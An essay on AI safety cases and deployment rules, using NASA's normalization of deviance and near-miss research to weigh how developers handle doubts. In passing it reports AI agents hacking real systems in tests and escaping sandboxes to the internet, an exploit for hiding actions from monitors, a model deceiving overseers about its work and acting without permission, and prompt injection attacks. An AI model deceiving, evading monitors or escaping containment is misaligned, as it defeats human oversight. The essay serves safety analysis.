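These events all happened in tests, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere. Anthropic and AISI had also switched off the safeguards that public models have. Reports from customer use have mostly been about people misusing models. In a September report on threats, Anthropic (2026) described outside actors who had abused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. Successful misuse counts against a claim that safeguards stop people from doing harm. The test events count mainly against claims about what a model will do when no one has asked it to harm real targets. A developer that filed both kinds of report as "cyber incidents" could easily reopen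 the wrong claim.

Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the incidents, and the results were partly reassuring. The cyber classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5, which block dangerous requests and outputs, would have stopped the first three. Another set, for its coding products, would have stopped two. But new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated too. For those monitors, biased reasoning is a common-cause doubt because it affects both the alignment leg and the safeguards leg.

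### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" when it released Claude Opus 5 in July. It raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report and gave the same rating when it released Opus 5.5 in September, so the newer model did not cause the change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

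The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also quotes the report's statement that Anthropic's arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The Next Web takes this to mean that the company was responding to uncertainty, not to new evidence. But the incidents were new evidence. Anthropic had not settled on what they showed in mid-August, since it had not yet withdrawn its claim that they were mainly operational failures.

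Raising the rating before the investigation was finished seems right, and Assurance 2.0 would have required something harsher. The reasons for raising it are now stronger than the ones Anthropic gave at the time. By September, the company had accepted that its audits had missed severe misalignment, which undercuts a central part of the argument for the "very low" rating.

The August report also contains reasons for doubt besides the incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists other disclosures, including training that put grading pressure on models' reasoning and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Grading pressure could teach a model to hide its reasoning, which could make the monitors that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident even less reliable.

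METR published a review of the report's misalignment section on 20 October. It also has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. If Anthropic's arguments still supported "very low" in August, no claim in them had failed, and outsiders have little basis for predicting which of METR's findings would change the rating again.

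## How repeated anomalies come to be accepted as normal

Anthropic raised its risk rating after its models broke into real systems. But organisations that keep seeing the same warning without a disaster often come to treat it as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance and described it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, reissued in 2015), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on a freezing morning in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

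### The damaged seals

Challenger's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. The second ring was a backup for the first. Under the design, the gas was not supposed to burn either ring.

According to Vaughan, NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol dealt with each case of damage in the same sequence. Engineers reported a sign of danger and officially acknowledged it. They reviewed the evidence and found a technical reason why the damage was tolerable. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew and returned. When engineers found the next damaged ring, they compared it with the damage they had last accepted instead of with the original design, so the range of damage they considered acceptable grew.

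| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring 0.28 inches thick | Engineers blamed holes in the protective putty and worked on the putty |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded a ring again | Engineers calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | With the rings at 53°F, the coldest so far, gas got past the first ring in two joints | Engineers concluded that cold made the problem worse but that the risk was acceptable |
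| April 1985 | A ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, and its backup eroded too | NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Vaughan found that nobody had broken the rules and that both engineers and managers believed the shuttle was safe to fly, although many people assumed after the accident that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her calling the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment". If she is right, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have prevented the launch.

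### Who had to prove what

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion and withdrew the recommendation. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was not safe. Normally, the people who wanted to fly had to show that it was safe.

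The engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA, but they had more than they used. They concentrated on flights with damage, one of which was at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. In joints of the type that failed, it counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the pattern was a good reason to postpone a launch at an air temperature of 36°F.

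The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to NASA treating its earlier successes as evidence of safety. Gas had once burned through a third of a ring's radius, and tests showed that a ring failed only when the damage reached the full radius. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge that cracks a third of the way through under a load it was supposed to carry undamaged. Such a bridge has no safety factor, even though it has not collapsed, because the crack means that its designers have misunderstood something.

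Safe flights were also weak statistical evidence that the joints were safe. Suppose the joints gave every flight a 4% chance of disaster. The shuttle would still have had a 38% chance of completing 24 flights in a row. A single safe flight is only 1.04 times more likely if the joints are harmless than if they carry this risk.

### Columbia and Nimrod

NASA repeated the pattern with insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which they had usable images. Because the shuttles kept landing safely, NASA came to treat foam damage as something to repair between flights.

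In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The accident board found that the engineers had to prove there was a danger. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. In the new preface to her book, Vaughan sees a similar decision-making process behind the accident.

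The British Nimrod accident is more relevant to safety cases, because the aircraft had one. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably touched a hot pipe, a hazard that the safety case should have identified.

Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, its main author, handed it over with more than 40% of the hazards still open and more than 30% unclassified. Thirty years of flying was evidence against frequent fires, but the purpose of the safety case was to find rare ones. Under Assurance 2.0, a case with so many unresolved doubts would not have supported its claim of safety.

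### Counting a near miss as a success

Laboratory experiments have produced the same error on a small scale. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure. In their first study, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a fictional project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure on a space mission. They rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure, even though only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

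In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or stop and wait. All received the same data on how often such storms cause failures. One group also read about earlier near misses, in which the rover had come through storms undamaged, and was more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this group was sensibly revising the odds based on new evidence, and concluded that the near misses had mainly made people feel safer, without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability of failure.

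A near miss provides two pieces of evidence. The hazard appeared, and it did not cause a disaster this time. Someone who records a near miss simply as a success uses the second piece and ignores the first. Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters:

| | Sound design | Flawed design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the hazard appears on a flight | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of disaster, if the hazard appears | 1% | 10% |
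| Chance of a near miss | 4.95% | 27% |
| Chance of a flight without disaster | 99.95% | 97% |

A near miss is about 5.5 times more likely if the design is flawed than if it is sound, so it should raise the estimated probability of a flaw from 10% to 38%. Someone who notes only that there was no disaster would lower the estimate to 9.7%.

If engineers already know how often the hazard appears, another near miss is evidence only about how likely the hazard is to cause a disaster when it appears, and it justifies a small increase in confidence. Engineers make an error when they accept this increase but ignore the hazard's appearance as evidence about the design.

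How people describe a near miss also affects what they do next. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with scenarios that included hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, but were more inclined to protect themselves if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. An incident report that ends with "no harm occurred" may therefore encourage people to take more risks, even if it is accurate.

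In these experiments, individuals made a few decisions about imaginary hazards. The results support one part of Vaughan's account, that good outcomes reassure people, but they cannot show that an organisation will relax its standards over several years.

### Telling learning from drift

After an accident, every accepted anomaly looks like an ignored warning. Vaughan tried to avoid this hindsight by reconstructing what the engineers knew at each point. She told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to people inside the organisation. However, outsiders usually also know the outcome when they judge that behaviour.

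Researchers also tend to choose cases that ended badly. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) examine the Challenger disaster, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. They acknowledge that these cases show how drift works, but not how often it ends in failure. Analysts of the wartime bombers had the opposite problem, because they saw only the planes that came home. Nobody has counted the organisations that accepted similar anomalies and were right.

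Explaining away an anomaly is sometimes justified. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. They traced most of the discrepancy to a badly connected fibre-optic cable. The explanation was convincing because they could measure the cable's effect separately, and measurements at other detectors showed that neutrinos from the same source did not travel faster than light.

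The best sign of learning is a written prediction, made before the next event, that the event could prove wrong. The O-ring record shows that such a prediction is not enough by itself.

| Question | Answer that suggests learning | The O-ring record |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone predict the next result? | Yes, with a stated limit | Yes, at most 0.090 inches of erosion |
| What happened when a result exceeded the limit? | Work stopped until a new explanation had passed a test | NASA imposed a constraint and waived it for each flight |
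| What did engineers compare new damage with? | The original requirement | Damage they had already accepted |
| Why did the acceptable range widen? | New evidence about the hazard | Some laboratory tests, and repeated safe returns |

An engineer could object, perhaps fairly, that the 0.171 inches of erosion occurred in a different type of joint from the one the prediction covered. But if people find a new reason to dismiss the failure each time a prediction fails, the predictions no longer test anything.

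Model M's developer could apply the same questions to the customer's log. Suppose the developer concludes that M did not do the work alone, because the customer typed the difficult commands. The developer can then predict that M will fail a rerun without the customer. A failure would support the developer's explanation a little. If M succeeds and the developer then decides that the rerun was unrealistic, the developer has probably started to drift toward accepting anomalies as normal.

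### The concept applied to AI

Security researchers were among the first to apply the concept to current AI systems. In December 2025, Johann Rehberger published *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay about companies that let AI agents act on text from untrusted sources. Attackers can hide instructions in that text, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Rehberger argues that companies relax human oversight because nothing has gone badly wrong so far, and that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

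Rehberger's evidence consists of demonstrated attacks and anecdotes about agents' mistakes. It shows that the hazard exists and that products expose their users to it, but it doesn't measure whether companies have become more careless over time. His claim would look stronger if companies had loosened their agents' permissions after months without an attack, and weaker if they had tightened them after each demonstration. Willison (2025), a programmer who recommended Rehberger's essay, shared the worry that nobody would act until an attack caused serious economic harm.

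In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the blogger linch warned AI researchers in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that normalization would set in unless they chose "bright red lines" in advance. The attack alone cannot confirm this prediction. OpenAI had missed some warnings or failed to act on them, whereas in Vaughan's sequence an organisation examines a warning and formally accepts the risk.

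Barkett and colleagues make the most detailed case. They describe four mechanisms that lead organisations to drift: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, organisational barriers that keep safety information from decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence. They find signs of all four in AI companies. For example, the companies write, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. Similarly, Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

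Barkett and colleagues are more confident than their evidence warrants when they say that the burden of proof in AI has shifted just as it did at NASA, so that people who urge caution have to prove their case. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, and the paper doesn't describe any release decision in which the shift happened. They also point to safety researchers who have resigned in protest, but people who resign are not a representative sample of staff.

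Barkett and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that "consistency is not proof". The same resignations and policy changes could come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions. AI staff are also much more aware of safety risks than NASA or Boeing staff were, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough. Normalization of deviance also requires a standard to deviate from, and AI has few mature standards, so a practice that would look reckless in aviation may be the first one anyone has tried in AI.

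Barkett and colleagues propose testing their claim by collecting successive versions of each company's safety policies and comparing the dates of changes with those of other events. If the companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information. If they are drifting, changes should follow moves by competitors, and the wording should become more permissive. The test is worthwhile, but its results may be hard to interpret when a rival's release and a safety incident occur in the same month. A policy can also become more permissive for a good reason, such as better safeguards.

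A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the same question. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, resigned and criticised "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Such pauses are some evidence against drift, at least if the company resumes only after fixing the problem.

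The blogger thezvi quotes two views of iterative deployment in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Miles Brundage, who regrets having helped to popularise the term, said companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. He objected to releasing products with known flaws, which speeds up releases but not learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a great success, and that if AI now proves too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned that from iterative deployment.

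Brundage's distinction is more useful because anyone can check whether a company knew about a flaw before release and what it expected to find out. By roon's standard, iterative deployment succeeds whether or not something goes wrong, so no outcome could count against it.

### Limits, reviewers and records

A limit is harder to adjust to fit an anomaly if it was set beforehand. NASA's experience suggests that the rules for waiving a limit matter as much as the limit. A manager could waive the 1985 launch constraint flight by flight. M's developer could decide before release to suspend access to M after one verified report of an unaided intrusion, and to let only someone outside the product team restore it.

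Barkett and colleagues suggest a similar rule for staged releases. They would require positive evidence of safety at each stage, because if a release moves to the next stage unless someone shows that it is failing, the people who urge caution again have the burden of proof.

Choosing the limit is harder in AI than in older industries. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out that nuclear engineering inherited risk thresholds from the Cold War, whereas governments have not agreed how much AI risk is tolerable. Until they do, a developer that sets its limits in advance will mostly be choosing its own.

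Reviewers who gain nothing from a release should be less inclined to accept a convenient explanation. Barkett and colleagues recommend outside evaluators who do not depend on AI developers for access or money. They also suggest an AI equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. METR's review of the Hugging Face attack fell short of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that the review was never meant to be a full investigation of the root causes.

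Independence does not guarantee a careful review either. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave criticised it for endorsing the work without examining it properly.

Written records can help with another weakness, which is that people forget why they dismissed a doubt. Usman Gohar and colleagues designed *Defeater Cards* (June 2026) partly for this purpose. Besides a doubt's rationale and severity, each card records its source, the assumptions behind it, the events that could trigger it, and any risk that remains. An illustrative card for the customer's log might contain these entries:

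| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | M completed an intrusion without human help |
| Status | Dismissed |
| Rationale | The session records show the customer typing the difficult commands |
| Underlying assumption | M could not have produced those commands itself |
| Reopen if | M succeeds in a rerun without the customer, another log shows no typed commands, or the developer changes M or its tools |
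| Remaining risk | M may still help people who already have some skill |

The assumption is probably the most valuable entry, because without it a later reviewer would see only that the customer had typed the commands and might not ask whether M could have done the same.

The evidence that the cards work is slight. Gohar and colleagues derived 16 documentation requirements from 46 papers and their own experience, then filled in cards for a drone and for a circuit made of DNA. They also published 12 more cards covering seven systems. They did not compare the cards with any other method or run a user study, which they leave for future work.

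In the two detailed examples, the drone's defeater is open and the DNA circuit's is mitigated, so neither shows a dismissed defeater. The drone card also shows that a complete form can contain weak reasoning. The card lists several causes of missed obstacles, including radar clutter, but its only remedy is to keep a camera from pointing too close to the sun. A reviewer can at least notice the mismatch, because the causes and the remedy are on the same page.

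Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", where a team leaves out serious doubts or adds many trivial ones to make a safety case look stronger. The cards cannot prevent this, and the researchers recommend outside assessment and automatic searches of logs and past failures.

Reviewers also need to read the cards together. Suppose M's developer dismisses five customer logs one after another, each with 90% confidence that it is false. If the five judgements are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one log is genuine. If they all depend on the same belief about M, the chance may be as low as 10%, but then a single mistake could make all five dismissals wrong.

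## Rules for deciding on deployment while doubts remain

M's developer can rarely be certain that it was right to dismiss a log, and it may never settle other doubts, such as whether M is sandbagging. It still has to decide whether to release M. It should choose a rule for that decision before it sees any logs, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose whichever rule permits the release.

At least seven rules are available. The table shows what each would mean for M just after the log arrives, using the example's illustrative numbers.

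| Rule | What the developer has to supply | Result for M |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until every defeater is closed | A complete list of doubts and their status | Withhold |
| Accept named residual risks | The likelihood and worst consequences of each doubt, and a threshold for concern | Withhold until someone resolves the log |
| Require a level of confidence | A probability for the claim, and a cut-off | Depends on the claim |
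| Let credible counter-evidence veto the release | A judgement about whether the log is credible | Withhold until someone discredits the log |
| Treat a capability as present unless excluded | Evidence about the safeguards | Strengthen the safeguards, then release |
| Restrict use to what the doubt does not touch | The limits of the doubt, and a way to enforce them | Release without network tools |
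| Compare expected losses | Probabilities, benefits, losses and the cost of delay | Investigate first |

### Waiting until every doubt is closed

Under Assurance 2.0, one open defeater leaves the top claim unsupported, so a developer who follows the framework strictly has to wait to deploy. The rule doesn't require estimating probabilities, and two people with the same list of doubts will reach the same decision.

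A developer that never accepted any remaining doubt would never release a capable model, so in practice the rule is only as strict as the standard for accepting doubts.

Waiting is also less clearly the safe choice once a model is in use, because the model keeps running while people investigate. Barrett and colleagues point out that finding a decisive doubt sooner shortens the time that people are exposed to the harm. They would start with doubts about the logic of the argument and rank the others by a score:

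(probability that the doubt proves correct + effect on confidence) / effort to resolve it

The developer can give each term a different weight. In their example, with equal weights, the doubt about whether monitoring would catch a new kind of cyberattack scores 1.38, and the doubt about whether managers would follow the shutdown plan under pressure scores 0.85.

The formula adds a doubt's probability to its effect on confidence. In the example, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65 but the effects are only 0.08 and 0.03, so the effects hardly change the ranking. A likely doubt that barely matters could outrank a less likely one that matters a great deal. Barrett and colleagues advise checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights, but multiplying the probability by the effect would probably work better.

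### Accepting named residual risks

A developer can also release a system with some doubts remaining if it can show that they are small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, measure the risk from a residual doubt as its likelihood multiplied by its consequences, both in the worst case. They then sort these risks by severity:

| Level | Meaning | Can it remain at the final assessment? |
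|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the threshold for concern | No |
| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if it is also manageable |
| Manageable | The developer has kept the number and combined severity of a class of minor risks below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind together stay below the threshold | Yes |

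The levels deal with the combined risk from many small doubts, which is easy to miss when people review doubts one at a time. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a tool that checks software automatically but leaves some cases for people to review. They say ten such cases might be acceptable, but not 100. Suppose M's developer sets its threshold at a 0.5% chance of harm, and each small doubt adds at most 0.04%. Ten doubts add at most 0.4%, which is below the threshold. But someone who compared each doubt separately with the threshold would also accept 100 of them, which together could add 4%.

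Bloomfield and Rushby also say a developer can never simply accept a doubt about whether a step in the argument holds. If reviewers suspect that the lower claims do not establish the upper one, the developer has to investigate and eliminate that doubt. M's developer could not simply accept the doubt about whether failing the tests shows inability, because the whole inability leg depends on that step.

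With the example's numbers, the log is a significant risk because it brings the chance of harm to 1%, twice the threshold. The developer therefore has to resolve it or improve the safeguards.

Other doubts are much harder to classify because nobody can estimate the risk they pose. Barrett and colleagues describe a developer that relies on monitoring after release to catch new kinds of cyberattack. If the developer doubts the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires it to assess the risk. But the developer chose monitoring because nobody could foresee the attacks, so nobody can estimate the harm they would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience in such cases, and note that Assurance 2.0 does not appear to provide a method for assessing the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby leave experts to judge both the risks and the threshold for now.

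That lets a developer close to its release date move a doubt from "open" to "accepted", which makes the top claim true although nobody has learned anything. Bloomfield and Rushby try to prevent this by requiring people to accept doubts consciously and record that they did. They also want evaluators to finish with a "sentencing statement", which sets out how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they have decided.

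A developer can write a reason for accepting any doubt, so a written reason is not enough by itself. Reviewers could check whether anything changed apart from the doubt's label. An accepted doubt should come with an estimate of the risk or a worst case, the name of the person who accepted it, and an event that would reopen it. A developer that can't estimate the risk even roughly has no basis for calling it small.

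### Requiring a set level of confidence

A developer could decide to release a model only if it is, say, 95% confident in the top claim. Barrett and colleagues found that reaching 95% required near-certainty about every component of even a small argument. Their example argument claimed that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. When they assigned the components illustrative confidence levels between 60% and 90%, multiplying them gave about 20% confidence in the claim, and the sum-of-doubts method gave zero.

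Both calculations also penalise thoroughness, because every added claim that is less than certain lowers the result. Barrett and colleagues warn that even 95% may be too low for the most serious risks.

The wording of the claim can matter more than the threshold. Given the log, M's developer is 80% confident that M is incapable of the intrusion, but 99% confident that M is not both capable of it and able to get past the safeguards. With the same evidence, a 95% threshold would block the release if applied to the first claim but permit it if applied to the second. Developers should therefore commit to both the claim and the threshold in advance.

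A probability also doesn't distinguish weak evidence from bad evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) observes that the usual notations for safety arguments generally lack a defined way to calculate confidence, and proposes a method that keeps belief, disbelief and uncertainty separate. This could show whether the missing 20% for M comes from an unexamined log or from a confirmed intrusion. The developer would need to set a limit on uncertainty as well as a cut-off for belief, because checking belief alone would lose this distinction.

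### Letting credible counter-evidence stop the release

Some evidence seems serious enough to stop a release by itself. Under a veto rule, M's developer would withhold M as soon as it had a credible rebutting defeater, so that favourable test results, however many, could not outweigh it.

Deciding which reports are credible is difficult, because a model with thousands of customers is likely to attract false ones. If every plausible report counted, most popular products would be blocked much of the time, and a company could block a rival's product with a forged log. The rule also ignores any safeguards that would keep the system safe even if the report were true.

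A veto works better when stopping does little harm and someone can lift the veto quickly. OpenAI has a rule like this for research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof is on the people who want to continue, whereas on the evening before the Challenger launch it was on those who wanted to delay.

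OpenAI proposed broader vetoes in September 2026. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review process. Another member of the team writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, the company has to start a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs.

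The dissent report is probably the best part of the guidelines, since it assigns someone to find defeaters and obliges the team to respond. The individual vetoes are useful only if executives will use them against their own company's plans. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. So they would not govern the decision to release a model like M to customers.

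### Assuming that the capability is there

The developer can assume that M is capable, rather than argue about it, and ask whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI uses a version of this rule. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development.

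In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though new models could pose a "High" risk. Two months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. OpenAI likewise took a precautionary approach to GPT-6 Astra, saying on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Help Net Security reports that this monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

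Under this assumption, M's risk is 5%. To get below the 0.5% threshold, the developer would have to make the safeguards ten times as reliable. It would then no longer need to settle how much weight to give the log.

Assuming the model has the capability is the right approach when the developer has good evidence about its safeguards and poor evidence about the model's abilities. It does not help if the same doubt affects both. If the log also showed that the safeguards had not reacted, a developer that assumed the capability would be relying entirely on safeguards it no longer trusted.

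The rule also needs a condition for when it applies. Hardly anyone can strictly rule out a capability, so a developer who applied "cannot rule out" to every conceivable danger would have to build safeguards against all of them. OpenAI limits the rule's scope by tracking only a few categories of risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but a danger outside those categories gets no precautionary rating, however uncertain the evidence.

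### Restricting the release

A doubt about one use of a model may not apply to its other uses. M's developer could release M without the tools that let it connect to other computers, or release it only to security teams that test their own networks. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

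Aviation engineers use a related idea to decide when a new aircraft can begin flying. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a critical failure must occur no more than about once in a billion hours, and that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to show this. With no other information, a system that has run for a given time without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for as long again. But if engineers have good reasons to be 95% confident that it contains no critical faults, they can expect it to run for another ten times as long. At first they need assurance only for a few aircraft over a few months, and they extend it as experience accumulates.

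A small initial release could likewise limit the harm from M while the developer learns more. But the aviation calculation depends on strong prior reasons to trust the system, which M's developer does not have. The developer would learn little about what M could do for an attacker from a few months without incidents among selected customers, and could easily take the same false reassurance from them that NASA took from safe flights.

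Relying on a restriction means claiming that it works, and that claim could be wrong. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access got limited access through a configuration error. M's customers might connect it to network tools through other software, so the developer would have to test the restriction as thoroughly as it tested M. Some doubts also affect every use of M. If M were willing to deceive its users, it would be untrustworthy as an accountant even without network tools.

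### Comparing expected losses

Barrett and colleagues suggest that executives list the possible actions and their consequences, give each consequence a value and a probability, and choose the action with the greatest expected benefit. For a cyber case, they list only two actions, approving the release or rejecting it. Adding a third option, investigating first, changes the best choice for M.

Suppose that releasing M brings a benefit of 10, that the harm would cost 2,000, and that an investigation costs 3 in delay. These values are illustrative and use the same unit. Assume also that the investigation settles whether M is capable, and that the developer withholds a capable M at no further gain or loss. Then

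value of releasing now = 10 − 2,000 × chance of harm

value of investigating = 10 × chance that M is not capable − 3

| Situation | Release now | Withhold | Investigate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 7.6 | 0 | 6.8 |
| After the report | −10 | 0 | 5 |
| After a report that weakens both legs | −190 | 0 | 5 |

Before the report, the chance of harm is 0.12%, so releasing M is slightly better than paying for an investigation. The report raises the chance of harm to 1%, which makes the expected loss from releasing M 20, twice the benefit. Investigating is then the best option, because the 80% chance that M is harmless is still high enough to justify it.

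The same formulas give the probabilities at which the developer's best decision changes. If the safeguards fail 5% of the time, the developer should release M if the chance that M is capable is below about 3.3%, investigate if it is between that and 70%, and withhold M without investigating if it is higher. If the safeguards fail half the time, the developer should release M only if that chance is below about 0.3%, a standard M would not have met even before the log arrived.

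When a report weakens both legs, investigating is still the best option in the table, but only because the table assumes a perfect investigation. Suppose the investigation misses the capability 10% of the time if M has it. A clean result would then leave a 2.4% chance that M is capable. If the safeguards are still thought to fail only 5% of the time, releasing M after a clean result is worth 7.6, and the investigation as a whole is worth about 3.2. If they fail half the time, releasing M even after a clean result is worth about −14. The developer would then withhold M whatever the result, so it should not run that investigation. It would need to find a much more reliable one or repair the safeguards.

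These results are less exact than they look. Before the report, releasing M was better than investigating only if the loss was below about 2,700, and nobody can estimate the loss from a major cyberattack precisely enough to distinguish 2,700 from 2,000. After the report, investigating is better than releasing M for any loss above 500, which is a much more reliable conclusion. A developer should trust the calculation only where large changes to the guessed inputs don't change the answer.

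### What OpenAI's decisions suggest about its rules

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mostly resemble the rule of investigating first. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that it wanted time to meet its standards.

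The configuration error incident led OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models again in September. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors.

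That claim is much narrower than saying that no route exists. A search that has just found several previously unknown flaws may well have missed others, so OpenAI seems to have accepted some residual risk and relied on its monitors to catch whatever got through. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, although as of late October they had not verified the fixes.

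By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly on planned tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. She also said that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

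This is reassuring, but the decision was easier than the one about M because OpenAI had its own test results instead of an unconfirmed report. OpenAI also lost fairly little by withholding the model, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The decision is little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a valuable model and a doubt that it could not confirm.

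Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the Critical cyber threshold. A company may need new rules when a model creates problems the old ones did not cover. Outsiders can check whether the new text permits anything the old text would have blocked. That would be a warning sign if the company could not point to better safeguards.

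### Promises to pause

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of companies' policies. A company commits to stopping development if a dangerous capability appears before it has suitable protections. This commitment makes it harder for the company to dismiss doubts when a release is near.

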